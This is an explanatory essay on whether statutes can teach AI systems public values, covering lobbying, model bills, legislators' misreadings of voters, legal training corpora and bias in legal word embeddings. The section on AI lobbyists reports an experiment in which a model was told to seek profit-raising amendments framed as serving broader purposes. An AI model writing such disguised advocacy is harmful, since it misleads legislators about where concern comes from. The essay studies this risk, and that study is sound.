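The background-check figures don't quite fit Iwasaki and colleagues' description of their evidence as "unequivocal". Adoption rises from 22 percent to 100 percent as support passes 90 percent, so responsiveness is very strong even though congruence is poor. Party control might explain the pattern, since the states with the most support may also be the ones Democrats run. These figures alone therefore can't establish the causal claim, which depends on the statistical model.

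The same findings show why a group's influence doesn't always distort the law. When gun-safety donations led a state to adopt background checks, they moved the law toward what most residents wanted. Baumgartner and colleagues found that business beat unions on 9 of the 11 issues where they opposed each other. But when business faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, it won on only 9 issues and lost on 7. Citizen groups can also tell legislators about problems that few voters have noticed, such as needle injuries among hospital workers. Congress passed a law to reduce those injuries with no votes against it.

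So a developer can't clean a legislative corpus by deleting every law that a lobby supported. That would remove laws on background checks and needle injuries along with the favors to banks. The developer would need to know whether each lobby wanted what the public wanted, and that again requires evidence about the public from outside the law.

### Bills that arrive already written

Outside groups can also write draft laws, called *model bills*, for legislators to introduce. The best-known source is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose members include companies and conservative state legislators.

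In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez used leaked ALEC documents and text comparisons to find out which legislators relied on the group. Conservatives relied on it more, as did legislators with little staff, time in session or experience. A finished bill may well appeal to legislators who lack the resources to write their own. This is a problem for the idea that statutes contain legislators' expert judgment of public opinion, because the legislators least equipped to make that judgment copy the most.

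*Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, produced a larger count. It compared known model bills with nearly a million bills from Congress and all 50 states and found more than 10,000 near-copies introduced over eight years, of which more than 2,100 became law. ALEC's models accounted for nearly 2,900 of the introductions and more than 600 of the laws. The title of one model bill, the Asbestos Transparency Act, suggested that it would help people exposed to asbestos, but the bill made it harder for them to win compensation. A learner that relied on the title would infer the opposite of the law's purpose.

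Near-copies were about 1 percent of the bills the reporters examined, but that figure depends on how the matching works. A simple program splits each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and reports a match when a large enough share of the model bill's runs also appear in the other bill. Replacing every fifth word leaves no run intact, even though four-fifths of the words are unchanged. Strict matching therefore misses bills that borrow an idea and reword it.

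Loose text matching can flag bills that weren't copied, because two bills may share standard legal phrases or quote the same federal law. A match also doesn't show who copied whom. Florida passed its "stand your ground" law on self-defense in 2005, and ALEC adopted a model bill based on it later that year. A program designed to treat the model bill as the original would wrongly list ALEC as the source of Florida's law. Legislators can also amend a copied bill so heavily before passing it that the copied text is no longer recognizable, so researchers need to compare the final text as well as the first draft.

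Even a correct match is evidence only of who wrote the words. Each legislature still has to vote on the bill, and voters may like it. Few people would call it undemocratic that states have copied much of their commercial law from the Uniform Commercial Code, which legal experts drafted so that a contract would mean the same thing across state lines.

But copying does affect how much a learner can infer from the details. If 15 states pass the same bill, that may be 15 separate signs that legislators thought its general aim was acceptable. But one drafter chose any particular exemption in it, and the legislators may never have noticed it, so the 15 laws aren't 15 separate judgments that the exemption belongs there. Nay hopes to learn what people value in particular situations, and the details that would show this are the ones a model bill's author controls.

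### AI systems as lobbyists

AI systems now draft and persuade well. Nay's *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* records that they did both badly in January 2023. Nay asked an OpenAI model whether congressional bills were relevant to particular companies, and it was right on 75.1 percent of 485 bill-company pairs. Answering "not relevant" every time would have scored 70.9 percent, or about 20 fewer correct answers. The model's immediate predecessor scored only 52.2 percent, and Nay reasonably treated the improvement as the important result.

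Nay also had the model write letters to the sponsors of relevant bills. Its first letter for a drug company warmly supported a bill to let Medicare negotiate drug prices, which the company's lobbyist would not have done. Nay then told it to seek changes that would raise the company's profits, and to present them as serving broader purposes. The next letter still praised the bill, but asked that negotiators consider the cost of research and marketing, and gave fair prices as the reason. A legislator who took many such letters as evidence of public concern would be mistaken, because the letters would reflect the companies' instructions to their software.

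Nay also thought cheap lobbying might help charities and ordinary citizens more than it would help companies that can already afford professional lobbyists. He worried most about state and local governments, where automated influence would be harder to notice and might have more effect.

Governments have since started using AI in lawmaking too. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on stolen water meters before learning that a councilman had used ChatGPT to write it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to help draft new laws and revise old ones. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. None of these cases shows that AI has moved laws away from what people want. The councilman asked for an ordinance on water meters and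 got one, much as he might have from a clerk.

AI companies and their investors also spend money on politics. Leading the Future, a political group that favors light national regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stricter rules. Rich groups have attracted rich opponents, as they did on many of the issues Baumgartner and colleagues studied. But here some of the money on both sides comes from companies that would train any future value learner, or from their executives, so the developers are helping to shape the laws it would learn from.

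### The loop

Suppose an AI system learns what the public wants from statutes. Companies and legislative staff then use it to write letters, amendments and bills. Some of its wording and assumptions end up in new statutes, and developers train the next system on those statutes. The second system will learn part of the first one's output as if it were the public's values.

How much harm this does depends on two things: how far the AI system pushes, and how much of the law it influences. Imagine that the public wants companies to delete customers' location data after 30 days. Each AI system learns the current legal limit and argues for a limit five days longer, because its corporate users ask it to. Let *a* be the weight that the system's proposal gets in each new law, with the public's preference getting the rest. If *L* is the limit the system has learned, then

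new limit = (1 − *a*) × 30 + *a*(*L* + 5).

Repeating this many times brings the limit to 30 + 5*a*/(1 − *a*) days. If the AI system's proposals get a weight of one-fifth, the limit settles at about 31 days, so the loop has little effect. If they get four-fifths, it settles at 50 days, although no system ever proposed more than five days beyond the existing law. Without the five-day push, the limit would return to 30 days for any weight below one, but more slowly the more weight the AI had. The loop would then delay the correction of old errors without adding new ones.

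Real lawmaking is more complicated than this example, and opposing groups would use AI systems to push the other way. But the example explains why Nay's warning could be right even if no AI system has goals of its own. A small, consistent slant is enough if the systems have a large share of the influence and each one learns from the results of the one before it.

The loop is also a problem for people who want AI systems to follow the law without treating it as evidence of public opinion. Kolt and colleagues base much of their case on law coming from transparent and publicly accountable processes. If a legislature votes openly on a bill but doesn't know that one company's AI system wrote both the bill and most of the letters supporting it, the process is only partly transparent and accountable.

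A developer could try to break the loop by identifying AI-influenced laws and giving them less weight. Disclosure rules would help, and Nay asked in 2023 how lobbying law should change to provide them. Text matching probably wouldn't help, because it caught thousands of model bills that legislators had copied almost word for word, and an AI system can rewrite the same bill differently for each of the 50 states.

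## Do legislators know and follow what voters want?

Nay ranks statutes above polls because he expects legislators to read public opinion expertly and vote accordingly. If they do, they should be able to tell when a pile of letters reflects the views of only a few companies, and their laws might deserve more trust than polls. Political scientists have tested both assumptions by asking politicians to estimate what their constituents think and by comparing legislators' votes with their constituents' votes on the same laws.

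### Voting on the same text

A pollster usually asks about the general idea of a law, while a legislator votes on its exact wording. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, published online in 2025, Matsusaka avoided this problem by studying veto referendums. In 23 American states, citizens who object to a new law can collect signatures to put it on the ballot, and a majority of voters can then strike it down. Matsusaka found district-level results for 33 challenged laws, passed in 10 states between 1998 and 2020. He compared each district's result with how its legislators had voted on the law, using 4,192 *roll-call votes* (individual legislators' recorded votes on a bill).

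The laws covered subjects as varied as same-sex marriage, casinos, plastic bags and the University of North Dakota's "Fighting Sioux" nickname. One was McAdams's example, a ban on smoking in restaurants and bars, which South Dakota's legislature passed in 2009 and voters upheld.

Legislators voted with the majority of their district 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin flips. Other counts that Matsusaka cites range from 58 percent for a sample of US Senate votes to 79 percent for state legislators. Voters upheld 18 of the 33 laws and repealed 15. Legislators had voted with their district's majority 79.6 percent of the time on the upheld laws, but only 48.8 percent of the time on the repealed ones.

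Matsusaka thinks 66 percent probably understates how often legislators match their districts on laws in general. A challenge in California now takes more than half a million signatures, and few people would go to that trouble over a law that most voters like. Legislators are therefore more likely to have misjudged or ignored the public on challenged laws than on others. He suggests that the upheld laws are more typical. He may be right, but the way the sample was selected raises the 79.6 percent match rate for those laws. Every law in the sample passed, so most legislators voted yes, and where most districts later voted yes too, most of those votes were bound to match.

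Legislators can also follow their districts and still pass a law the public opposes. Of the 33 laws, legislators' votes matched their districts' views most often, 92.4 percent of the time, on a 2003 California law requiring companies to provide health coverage, and voters repealed it. Suppose three districts have the same number of voters, and a law has 55 percent support in two of them and 20 percent in the third. If all three legislators follow their districts, the law passes two to one, although only 43 percent of voters support it.

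A value learner trained only on current statutes would not learn from the 15 repealed laws. But in the 27 states that have no veto referendum, similar laws would probably have stayed in force.

Using the same votes, Matsusaka found in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation* (2025) that responsiveness was almost useless for predicting congruence. Responsiveness was somewhat higher on the laws that voters repealed than on the ones they upheld. The more a district liked a repealed law, the more likely its legislators were to vote for it, but too many legislators from districts that disliked the law also voted for it. The more encouraging studies of state policy mostly measure responsiveness, so this finding is a reason for caution about them. However, Matsusaka compared districts at one moment, while those studies followed states over decades.

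### Conviction against constituency

Matsusaka then classified each legislator and each law as conservative or progressive, and checked whether the legislator's ideology pointed the same way as the district's vote. Legislators voted with their district 92.9 percent of the time when it did and 27.9 percent of the time when it didn't. Together with the overall match rate of 66 percent, these figures imply that legislators voted with their ideology about 84 percent of the time.

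This comparison is slightly circular, because Matsusaka mainly classified laws by how each party's legislators had voted on them. But the gap was about as large when he classified laws by how Democratic and Republican districts voted in the referendum, and larger when he used the party of each bill's sponsors.

Constituents' opinions did make some difference. These are his estimates of the chance that a legislator would vote for a law:

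| Share of the district in favor | Legislator ideologically opposed | Legislator in the middle | Legislator ideologically in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 49% | 78% |
| 50% | 35% | 61% | 86% |
| 60% | 50% | 72% | 94% |

Legislators were more likely to vote for a law they liked when 60 percent of their district opposed it than for a law they disliked when 60 percent of their district wanted it. In the table, as district support rises from 40 to 60 percent, ideological opponents of a law become about 2.5 times as likely to vote for it, but supporters become only 1.2 times as likely. This suggests that laws are better evidence of public support when their ideological opponents also vote for them, much as McAdams expects of laws that pass despite organized opposition.

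Legislators shared their district's general leaning, judged by its last vote for president, about 88 percent of the time, whether or not their vote on the law matched what the district wanted. Most mismatches therefore occurred between legislators and districts with the same leaning. Usually the district had departed from that leaning on the issue, as when a Republican district favors the minimum wage, while the legislator kept to the usual conservative or progressive position. Statutes will therefore tend to make the public look more consistently ideological than it is. An AI trained on them could reasonably make the often mistaken inference that people who want lower taxes also want a lower minimum wage.

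### Fear of losing, or a good choice at the start

Elections can produce representative laws through accountability, where legislators do what voters want because they fear losing their seats. Elections can also work through selection, where voters choose a candidate who already agrees with them and she then votes as she thinks best. McAdams's theory depends on accountability. If he is right, legislators should match their districts more closely when their seats are at risk, when they can run again and when the press is watching.

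Legislators who had won their last election by less than 10 points did slightly worse, matching their districts 60.4 percent of the time, compared with 67.7 percent for the rest. The kind of legislator each district elects explains this fairly well. A heavily Democratic district will almost certainly elect someone who shares most voters' outlook, whereas an evenly split one may elect someone who disagrees with the majority on many laws. The majority's view is also harder to determine in an evenly split district.

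The results on term limits give McAdams only weak support. Legislators matched their districts 61.4 percent of the time in states with term limits, compared with 71.3 percent elsewhere. If fear of losing caused that gap, legislators in their final permitted term should have the worst record, because they could not run for re-election. But they were only one to three percentage points less likely to match than other legislators, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between states probably has other causes, such as differences in which laws reached the ballot.

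The evidence on media attention is mixed. Legislators matched their districts 17 points more often on laws that had made the front page of the state's leading newspaper than on laws it had ignored. When Matsusaka compared each legislator's votes on prominent and obscure laws, the difference fell to about 5 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Attention varies from law to law, and he had only 33 laws, so a few unusual ones could create or hide a pattern. McAdams's claim that legislators follow opinion on publicized laws could still be right.

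Overall, though, these results fit poorly with the theory that legislators follow voters because they fear losing office. A defender could object that this fear may already have shaped what Matsusaka calls ideology. He measured ideology mostly from legislators' past votes, so a legislator who adjusted to her district years ago would look like someone who had always agreed with it. Matsusaka answers that two senators from the same state often have very different scores, and that a legislator's score changes little when his constituency does. Fear might also affect which bills party leaders bring to a vote, an effect that a study of individual votes on bills that passed would miss. That would fit Warshaw's account of Virginia, where Republicans accepted the Medicaid expansion after nearly losing the legislature.

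If voters influence laws mainly by selecting legislators, statutes are still evidence of public attitudes, but less specific evidence than Nay needs. A law would mainly reflect which side won the last election, and only indirectly what voters think about plastic bags or casinos. Legislators would not need to know public opinion well, because they would be voting their own opinions. A value learner could get much of the same information from election returns.

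### The Alaskan wolves

In 2000, Alaska's legislature passed a law letting hunters use airplanes to hunt wolves, although voters had banned this kind of hunting in a ballot initiative less than four years earlier. The bill passed 14 to 5 in the Senate and 27 to 11 in the House. Some legislators who vote against their districts may have misread them, but that can't explain this law, because each legislator could look up how his or her constituents had voted on the ban. Voters then rejected the law in a referendum, both statewide and in 29 of the 40 House districts. A value learner trained on the law before the referendum would have wrongly inferred that Alaskans approved of hunting wolves from the air.

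Matsusaka also doubts that honest mistakes explain many of the other mismatches. A legislator who talks to a few dozen constituents could easily misjudge a district that splits 51 to 49, but not one that splits 75 to 25. Yet in districts where the majority was larger than 70 percent, legislators whose ideology conflicted with the majority's view voted with the majority only 24 percent of the time.

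His test works if legislators' errors are small and random. It would fail if legislators misjudged public opinion by 20 or 30 points in the same direction, because they could then misread even a very lopsided district.

### How wrong politicians are about voters

Errors of that size do occur. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, used 3,765 surveys from 2012 and 2014 in which state legislators and candidates estimated what percentage of people in their district agreed with various policies. They compared these estimates with a very large national survey. The first seven rows of this table are from 2014, and the last two are from 2012 and use somewhat older opinion data.

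| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always allowed as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for undocumented immigrants with jobs and no felonies | 46% | 37% |
| Letting employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |
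| Letting police question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |
| Universal health care | 57% | 43% |
| Abolishing all federal welfare programs | 9% | 32% |

On every issue in Broockman and Skovron's survey, politicians on average thought the public was more conservative than it was. Republicans made larger errors, but Democrats underestimated support for background checks by 32 points. Incumbents of both parties erred in the same direction, and politicians in competitive districts did only slightly better than others. In districts where both candidates answered, the Republican usually thought the district was more conservative than the Democrat did, so at least one of them was wrong.

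McAdams treats a statute as something like an average of the polls legislators relied on. Most of the politicians in this survey reported taking no polls, and those who took more polls were not significantly more accurate.

Politicians tended to give higher estimates of support for a policy where support was higher, but their average estimate was too conservative in high-support and low-support districts alike. This could help explain why Iwasaki and colleagues found that states with more support for background checks were more likely to require them, yet many states with large majorities in favor did not. A legislator who believes that only half of his district wants background checks can vote against them and sincerely think he is representing his constituents.

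Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians misjudge public opinion because the people who contact them are unrepresentative. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to have contacted their member of the House of Representatives. Gun owners were nearly twice as likely as the general public to contact elected officials, and gun owners who belonged to the National Rifle Association were nearly four times as likely. This would explain why the errors on guns were so large. It also suggests that the errors could shrink or reverse when the other side is angrier, so American politicians today may not make the same errors.

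### Looking for the same bias elsewhere

Politicians in other countries are no better at estimating public opinion. *Inaccurate Politicians* (Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues) reports interviews with 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. Those in Belgium, Canada and Germany estimated national or regional support for eight prominent policy proposals. They put the majority on the wrong side 29 percent of the time, and their estimates were off by 17.6 percentage points on average. Ordinary citizens given the same task got the majority wrong 34 percent of the time and were off by 20.9 points. So politicians knew only a little more about public opinion than the public did. They also weren't clearly better at estimating what their own party's voters wanted.

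In 70 percent of these mistakes, at least 60 percent of the public was on one side, so most weren't about closely divided questions. Walgrave and colleagues concede that politicians might do better if they had to cast a real vote, since they could look up a poll first. But the issues they chose were already getting a lot of attention, so good information should have been available.

Individual errors would matter less if they were independent. If each member of a chamber of 25 independently had a 71 percent chance of identifying the majority view correctly, most of the chamber would be right about 99 percent of the time. This version of the jury argument would help Nay most. But pooling the members' estimates doesn't remove an error that most of them share. Broockman and Skovron averaged the estimates of hundreds of American politicians, and the average estimate of support for background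 checks was still 36 points too low.

Other researchers have confirmed parts of the American result. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, used the same four-country interviews and found that 81 percent of politicians overestimated how conservative voters were, especially on pensions. Immigration was an exception in Canada and Germany, where politicians thought the public was more liberal than it was. There was less evidence for the proposed cause, that conservative citizens contact politicians more. Except on pensions, they weren't consistently more likely to do so.

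The conservative tilt may not be general among political elites either. In the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, Grossmann discusses a later study with one of its researchers. The study found less evidence of an overall conservative bias but a large false-consensus effect, in which elites tend to believe the public agrees with them.

American politicians' misperceptions of public opinion ranged from 4 to 36 points, depending on the issue, and on immigration the direction of the error varied by country. A developer correcting for these errors therefore couldn't just shift every inference left by a fixed amount.

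### Seeing their own views in the voters

The false-consensus effect also appears in the longest record of what politicians think voters want. Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, combined six surveys of Swedish members of parliament, from 1985 to 2006, with surveys that asked voters the same questions. On 24 issues, members correctly identified what most of their own party's voters wanted 73 percent of the time. The predicted chance of a correct answer was 90 percent when the member agreed with those voters and 52 percent, barely better than chance, when the member disagreed.

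This complicates Matsusaka's argument that fear of losing doesn't drive legislators' votes. A legislator who assumes that her voters agree with her can be afraid of losing and still vote with her ideology every time. She would vote the same way in a safe seat, in a marginal one and in her final term, which is roughly what Matsusaka found. Legislators could therefore mostly follow their own convictions, as his results show, and still care what voters think.

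Whether legislators misread voters or knowingly depart from their wishes, a value learner faces the same problem, because the statute reflects the legislators' views more than the voters'. The distinction matters more to anyone hoping to fix the problem, since better information could help legislators who have misread their districts but wouldn't have helped in Alaska.

Pereira also found that Swedish members' errors favored people with more political resources. When white-collar voters disagreed with the majority of a party's supporters, members were 12 percentage points less likely to identify the majority's position correctly. The drop was 11 points for college graduates and only 4 for people with high incomes. Disagreement by blue-collar or less educated voters caused no similar drop. The bias was weaker among members who often met with blue-collar unions, which suggests that it depends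 partly on whom politicians talk to.

Congressional staff can pass on the same errors to legislators. Pereira reanalyzed survey data on these staff and found that their beliefs about public opinion also leaned toward the opinions of high-status voters and toward their own.

Nay hopes to weight laws by how well they express public attitudes. This would be easier if some kinds of legislators were reliably good judges of opinion, but follow-up studies haven't found any pattern in which legislators judge it well, according to The Loop's *How well do politicians understand what matters to voters?*. The article adds that politicians also have to judge which issues voters care about most. A legislator who is poor at guessing what percentage of voters support a policy might still be good at this, and Nay could argue that statutes reflect voters' priorities better than a yes-or-no poll does.

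### Giving politicians better information

Pereira tested whether he could reduce the errors. In November 2018, two weeks before two Swiss referendums, 2,917 local officials predicted how their own municipalities would vote. He could check the predictions against actual votes, so faulty polling couldn't explain the errors. The officials picked the winning side 72 percent of the time, even though Switzerland's frequent referendums gave them plenty of past results to learn from.

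Before making their predictions, randomly chosen officials guessed how common certain groups were in their municipality and then saw the true figures. For a proposal to put the Swiss constitution above international treaties, the groups were foreign-born citizens and supporters of the nationalist party behind the proposal. The exercise made officials 6.4 percentage points more likely to predict the local majority correctly on that proposal. For a less prominent proposal about farmers who keep cows with horns, the gain was about 3 points and could have been due to chance. Warning officials that people tend to project their own views onto others did not further improve accuracy.

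In 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special session of the state legislature. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than their colleagues to vote the way their constituents wanted.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, points out that the original analysis didn't allow for legislators sharing the survey results. If those who received the results told colleagues who hadn't, the survey may have influenced both halves of the legislature, and comparing the halves could understate its effect.

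The experiment suggests that legislators will follow their constituents more closely when they know what those constituents want, at least on some questions. Legislators may feel less strongly about a list of spending proposals than about hunting wolves from the air. The experiment is also direct evidence against ranking statutes above polls. If the legislators had already known their districts' views as well as Nay assumes, one survey would have given them little reason to vote differently.

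## What statute books over-represent and leave out

Even if a legislature always followed public opinion, a value learner would learn most about whatever its training text covers most often, which may have little to do with what the public cares about. What it learns also depends on which documents developers have collected, and most of those aren't statutes.

### Mostly not statutes

The best-known open collection of legal text is *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022), which holds about 256 gigabytes from 35 sources. These are some of them:

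| Source | Size (GB) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Court opinions and filings from the CourtListener archive | 148.6 | 58% |
| Business contracts | 56.0 | 22% |
| Decisions on appeals for veterans' benefits | 17.6 | 7% |
| State statutes | 9.0 | 3.5% |
| Congressional hearings | 8.2 | 3.2% |
| Bills in Congress since 2013 | 1.7 | 0.7% |
| Federal regulations | 0.9 | 0.3% |
| Two Reddit forums on legal questions | 0.4 | 0.16% |
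| The US Code (federal statutes) | 0.36 | 0.14% |

State and federal statutes together make up less than 4 percent of the collection. A model trained on all of it would process about 16 pages of court opinions and filings for each page of statutes, and slightly more legal advice from Reddit than text from federal statutes.

Newer collections are larger but have a similar balance. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) describes one that covers the United States, Britain and the European Union and is at least ten times the size of *Pile of Law*. Company filings, court filings and patents are among its largest parts, and the US Code is among its smaller ones. *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (2025) describes a collection with more than 116,000 court and tribunal decisions, in which federal statutes supply only 2 or 3 percent of the text. Courts write much more than legislatures do. According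 to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), a Harvard project has digitized 6.7 million American cases from the past 360 years.

The argument from elections applies only to statutes. Federal judges hold their jobs for life, and a lawyer's brief contains whatever will help the client. Nay wants court decisions in the training data mainly to teach a system how to apply the law, but a developer who trained on one of these collections as it stands would also teach the system values from those decisions.

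A developer could use statutes alone. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) describes a collection with 3 billion characters of American state statutes, alongside 1.8 billion characters of state regulations. But even a collection containing only legislation may include little that elected members wrote or debated. Sevim, Şahinuç and Koç (2022) gathered legislation from several countries for *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*. Of the roughly 150,000 British documents, only 8,160 were public general acts, the ordinary statutes that Parliament passes. Nearly 127,000 were statutory instruments, detailed rules that ministers make under powers Parliament has given them. Parliament rarely rejects these instruments, and few voters hear of them, so by McAdams's reasoning they should reveal very little about public attitudes.

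### Length, copies and countries

A language model learns by predicting the next word, and in ordinary training each word counts about equally. Federal law defines murder in 10 words, as "the unlawful killing of a human being with malice aforethought". The section of the tax code on depreciation, which governs how quickly businesses can write off their equipment, runs to many thousands of words. A model trained on both would see hundreds of times as many words about depreciation, although nobody thinks Americans care more about it than about murder. The section is long because businesses own many kinds of equipment and their accountants look for loopholes.

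The amount of text that statutes devote to technical subjects need not mislead a capable model, which could learn from the penalties that murder is worse than a false depreciation claim. Length is a bigger problem if the model estimates how much people value something from how often the law protects it, because technical subjects will then dominate.

Counting each section once, regardless of length, would help only a little. The state collection has about 61 times as many characters as the US Code but only about 33 times as many sections, so switching from characters to sections nearly doubles the relative weight of federal law. Neither ratio measures how much people care about federal matters, and drafters choose section breaks mostly for convenience.

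Copied bills, which repeat one author's choices in many states, need a different correction. All five of the major training pipelines that Henderson and colleagues compare already remove duplicates for other reasons, mostly with software that finds pages with nearly the same wording. This would keep a model bill's author from getting extra weight, but it would also delete the evidence that several legislatures had agreed to the bill. Suppose 15 states pass the same bill to ban an insecticide, and one state passes a law protecting its use. After the software removes the duplicates, the data would contain one law on each side. It would be better to keep a single copy of the text with a record of which legislatures passed it.

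The countries in a collection also matter. About 93 percent of the documents behind Law2Vec, an early set of word representations trained on legal text, were British or EU legislation. *Pile of Law* is in English and mostly American. Henderson and colleagues compared privacy rules and found that countries with similar levels of democracy make different choices. American courts normally publish the names of people charged with crimes, and federal courts almost never remove a criminal case from the public record. German courts leave identifying details out of their judgments, and some have fined people for publicizing a criminal history after it was removed from the record. A model trained mostly on American documents could easily learn that people have little claim to leave their past behind, and then apply that view to Germans.

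People who want AI systems to obey the law also have to choose which country's law. Kolt and colleagues list options including where the system operates, where its developer or user is located, and where the people it affects live. In their case, the choice determines which rules apply to a particular action, and lawyers have long experience with such conflicts. But an AI that learns values from law could blend several countries' attitudes during training, and choosing a jurisdiction later might not separate them.

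### Laws that outlast their supporters

Legislatures often have little reason to update a statute, even when a court has made it unenforceable, so public law isn't always the "up-to-date" knowledge base of values that Nay calls it. The US Supreme Court struck down Texas's ban on gay sex in *Lawrence v. Texas* in 2003, but the ban was still in the state's penal code more than twenty years later. Repealing it would have taken time and forced legislators to cast a vote that some of their supporters disliked, without changing anyone's rights in practice as long as the Court's decision stood.

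Training data that also included the Court's decision would show that the ban was void. But the decision records what six justices thought the Constitution required, so it isn't evidence of what Texans think either.

An unenforceable law can also become enforceable again. Arizona's near-total ban on abortion dated from 1864, when Arizona was a territory and no woman could vote for its legislature. The ban became unenforceable after *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. In April 2024, after the US Supreme Court had overturned *Roe*, the state supreme court held that Arizona could enforce it again. The legislature repealed it within weeks, and that November about 62 percent of voters approved a constitutional right to abortion. A value learner that read Arizona's statutes in 2023 would have found a law that most of the state's voters turned out to oppose.

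The Arizona law also shows why Nay's suggestion to give recent laws more weight would be hard to follow. The legislature renumbered the ban when it reorganized the criminal code in 1977, so a program that dated it by its current section would have been off by more than a century. The developer would have to trace each provision back to the vote that created it, then decide whether a later legislature that kept the wording had endorsed it or merely failed to remove it.

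Old provisions can still contain some information about public preferences. The US Supreme Court ended bans on interracial marriage in 1967, but Alabama's constitution kept its ban until a referendum in 2000, when about 40 percent of voters still voted to keep it. A learner that ignored the provision because it had no legal force would have missed the views of a large minority, but it would also have been wrong to treat the provision as the majority's view.

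Some laws still in force were shaped by elections in which many of the people affected couldn't vote. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a national minimum wage and required overtime pay, but left out farm workers. In the South many of these workers were Black, and poll taxes, literacy tests and violence kept most Black southerners from voting. Historians disagree about how much racism explains the exemption, since farm owners also had a financial interest in it. Congress later extended the minimum wage to many farm workers, but the federal exemption from overtime pay remains.

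The exemption's survival is weak evidence that later voters accept it, because Hare and Monogan's results suggest that legislatures don't reliably change laws that majorities dislike. Farm workers are also a small group and many are not citizens, so they still have few votes with which to object.

### Experiments with legal text

Researchers have measured bias in models trained on legal text, though mostly with fairly old technology. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. Words that appear in similar contexts get arrows that point in similar directions. To measure gender bias, Sevim and colleagues subtracted the arrow for "he" from the arrow for "she" and scaled the result to length one. Calling this gender arrow *g* and the arrow for some other word *w*, also of length one, the bias of the word is

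*g* · *w* = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. A score near −1 means that the word is close to "he" and a score near 1 that it is close to "she".

On this test, all but one of 57 crime-related words leaned toward "he" in Law2Vec. The exception was "complication", and "burglary" leaned furthest toward "he", at −0.23. In new embeddings trained on 327,248 legislative documents from Britain, the EU, Canada, Australia and Japan, the words leaned both ways in similar numbers, from −0.15 for "disregard" to 0.16 for "escape".

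Sevim and colleagues interpret the second result as bias in both directions, but it could be mostly noise. Their new embeddings use 300 numbers for each word. With that many dimensions, a word pointing in a random direction typically scores about 1/√300, or 0.06, away from zero, and the most extreme of 57 such words would reach about 0.13 on either side. The scores they found are only slightly more extreme, though the comparison is rough because word embeddings aren't truly random. The Law2Vec result is much harder to explain by chance, because nearly all the words lean the same way.

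They suspect the difference comes from US Supreme Court decisions, which were in Law2Vec's training data but not in theirs. Decisions describe real defendants, most of whom are men, while statutes describe hypothetical ones. The idea is sensible, though those decisions accounted for only 68 of Law2Vec's 123,066 files. If it is right, statutes do better than court decisions on this test, which would support Nay's argument.

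Sevim and colleagues tried to remove the bias with a standard method that subtracts the gender component from every word that should be neutral. The crime words' scores fell almost exactly to zero, but the bias remained in how words were grouped. To test this, they took the 500 words that had leaned most toward "he" and the 500 that had leaned most toward "she", leaving out words like "mother" that refer to gender by definition, and had a program sort the unlabeled words into two clusters. In the new embeddings, the clusters matched the original split perfectly before the correction and 99.8 percent of the time after it. For Japan, which supplied only 817 documents, the method failed altogether because the text lacked most of the word pairs the method needs.

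Nay hopes that methods from fairness research can correct for the law's neglect of some groups' views. This experiment suggests testing any such correction with a measure other than the one it was designed to improve. It also suggests that corrections may work worst for the places with the least text.

Two studies of word embeddings trained on American court opinions found racial bias. *Racial Bias Trends in the Text of US Legal Opinions* (Jinturkar et al., 2023) used more than 6 million cases from 1860 to 2009. In nearly all regions and periods, traditionally Black names were closer to unpleasant words and traditionally white names closer to pleasant ones. *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings* (Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr, 2022) found both racial and gender bias, and excluding historical documents didn't eliminate it. So a developer who includes court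 opinions can't remove the bias just by dropping the old ones. Some of the association may reflect who ends up in court and for what, rather than judges' attitudes, but a model learning values from the opinions could absorb it either way.

The closest study to a test of Nay's proposal used general language models and did not involve statutes. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They collected 30 answers from each model on each case and compared them with surveys of at least 1,500 people per case. They also searched five large collections of training text for documents about the same issues and had a language model rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision.

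The most informative results are for two versions of OLMo, the only models in the study known to have been trained on exactly one of these collections. Their answers correlated with the leanings of that collection at 0.57 and 0.63, but not significantly with public opinion. Most of the other models didn't match public opinion either. The evidence that training text caused the models' leanings is weaker than these figures suggest, because several models also correlated with collections they hadn't been trained on. With only 32 cases, the estimates are also imprecise. Still, if models tend to absorb the leanings of their training text, a model trained on statutes would probably absorb the leanings of statutes, including any toward the groups that most influenced them.

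None of these experiments trained a model on statutes and then compared the values it learned with public opinion. Such a test looks feasible now that researchers have a large collection of state statutes and good estimates of opinion in each state. The main difficulty would be separating what the model learned from statutes from what it learned from earlier training data. For example, a model pretrained on internet text may already have learned that most people favor background checks for gun buyers, whatever the statutes require.

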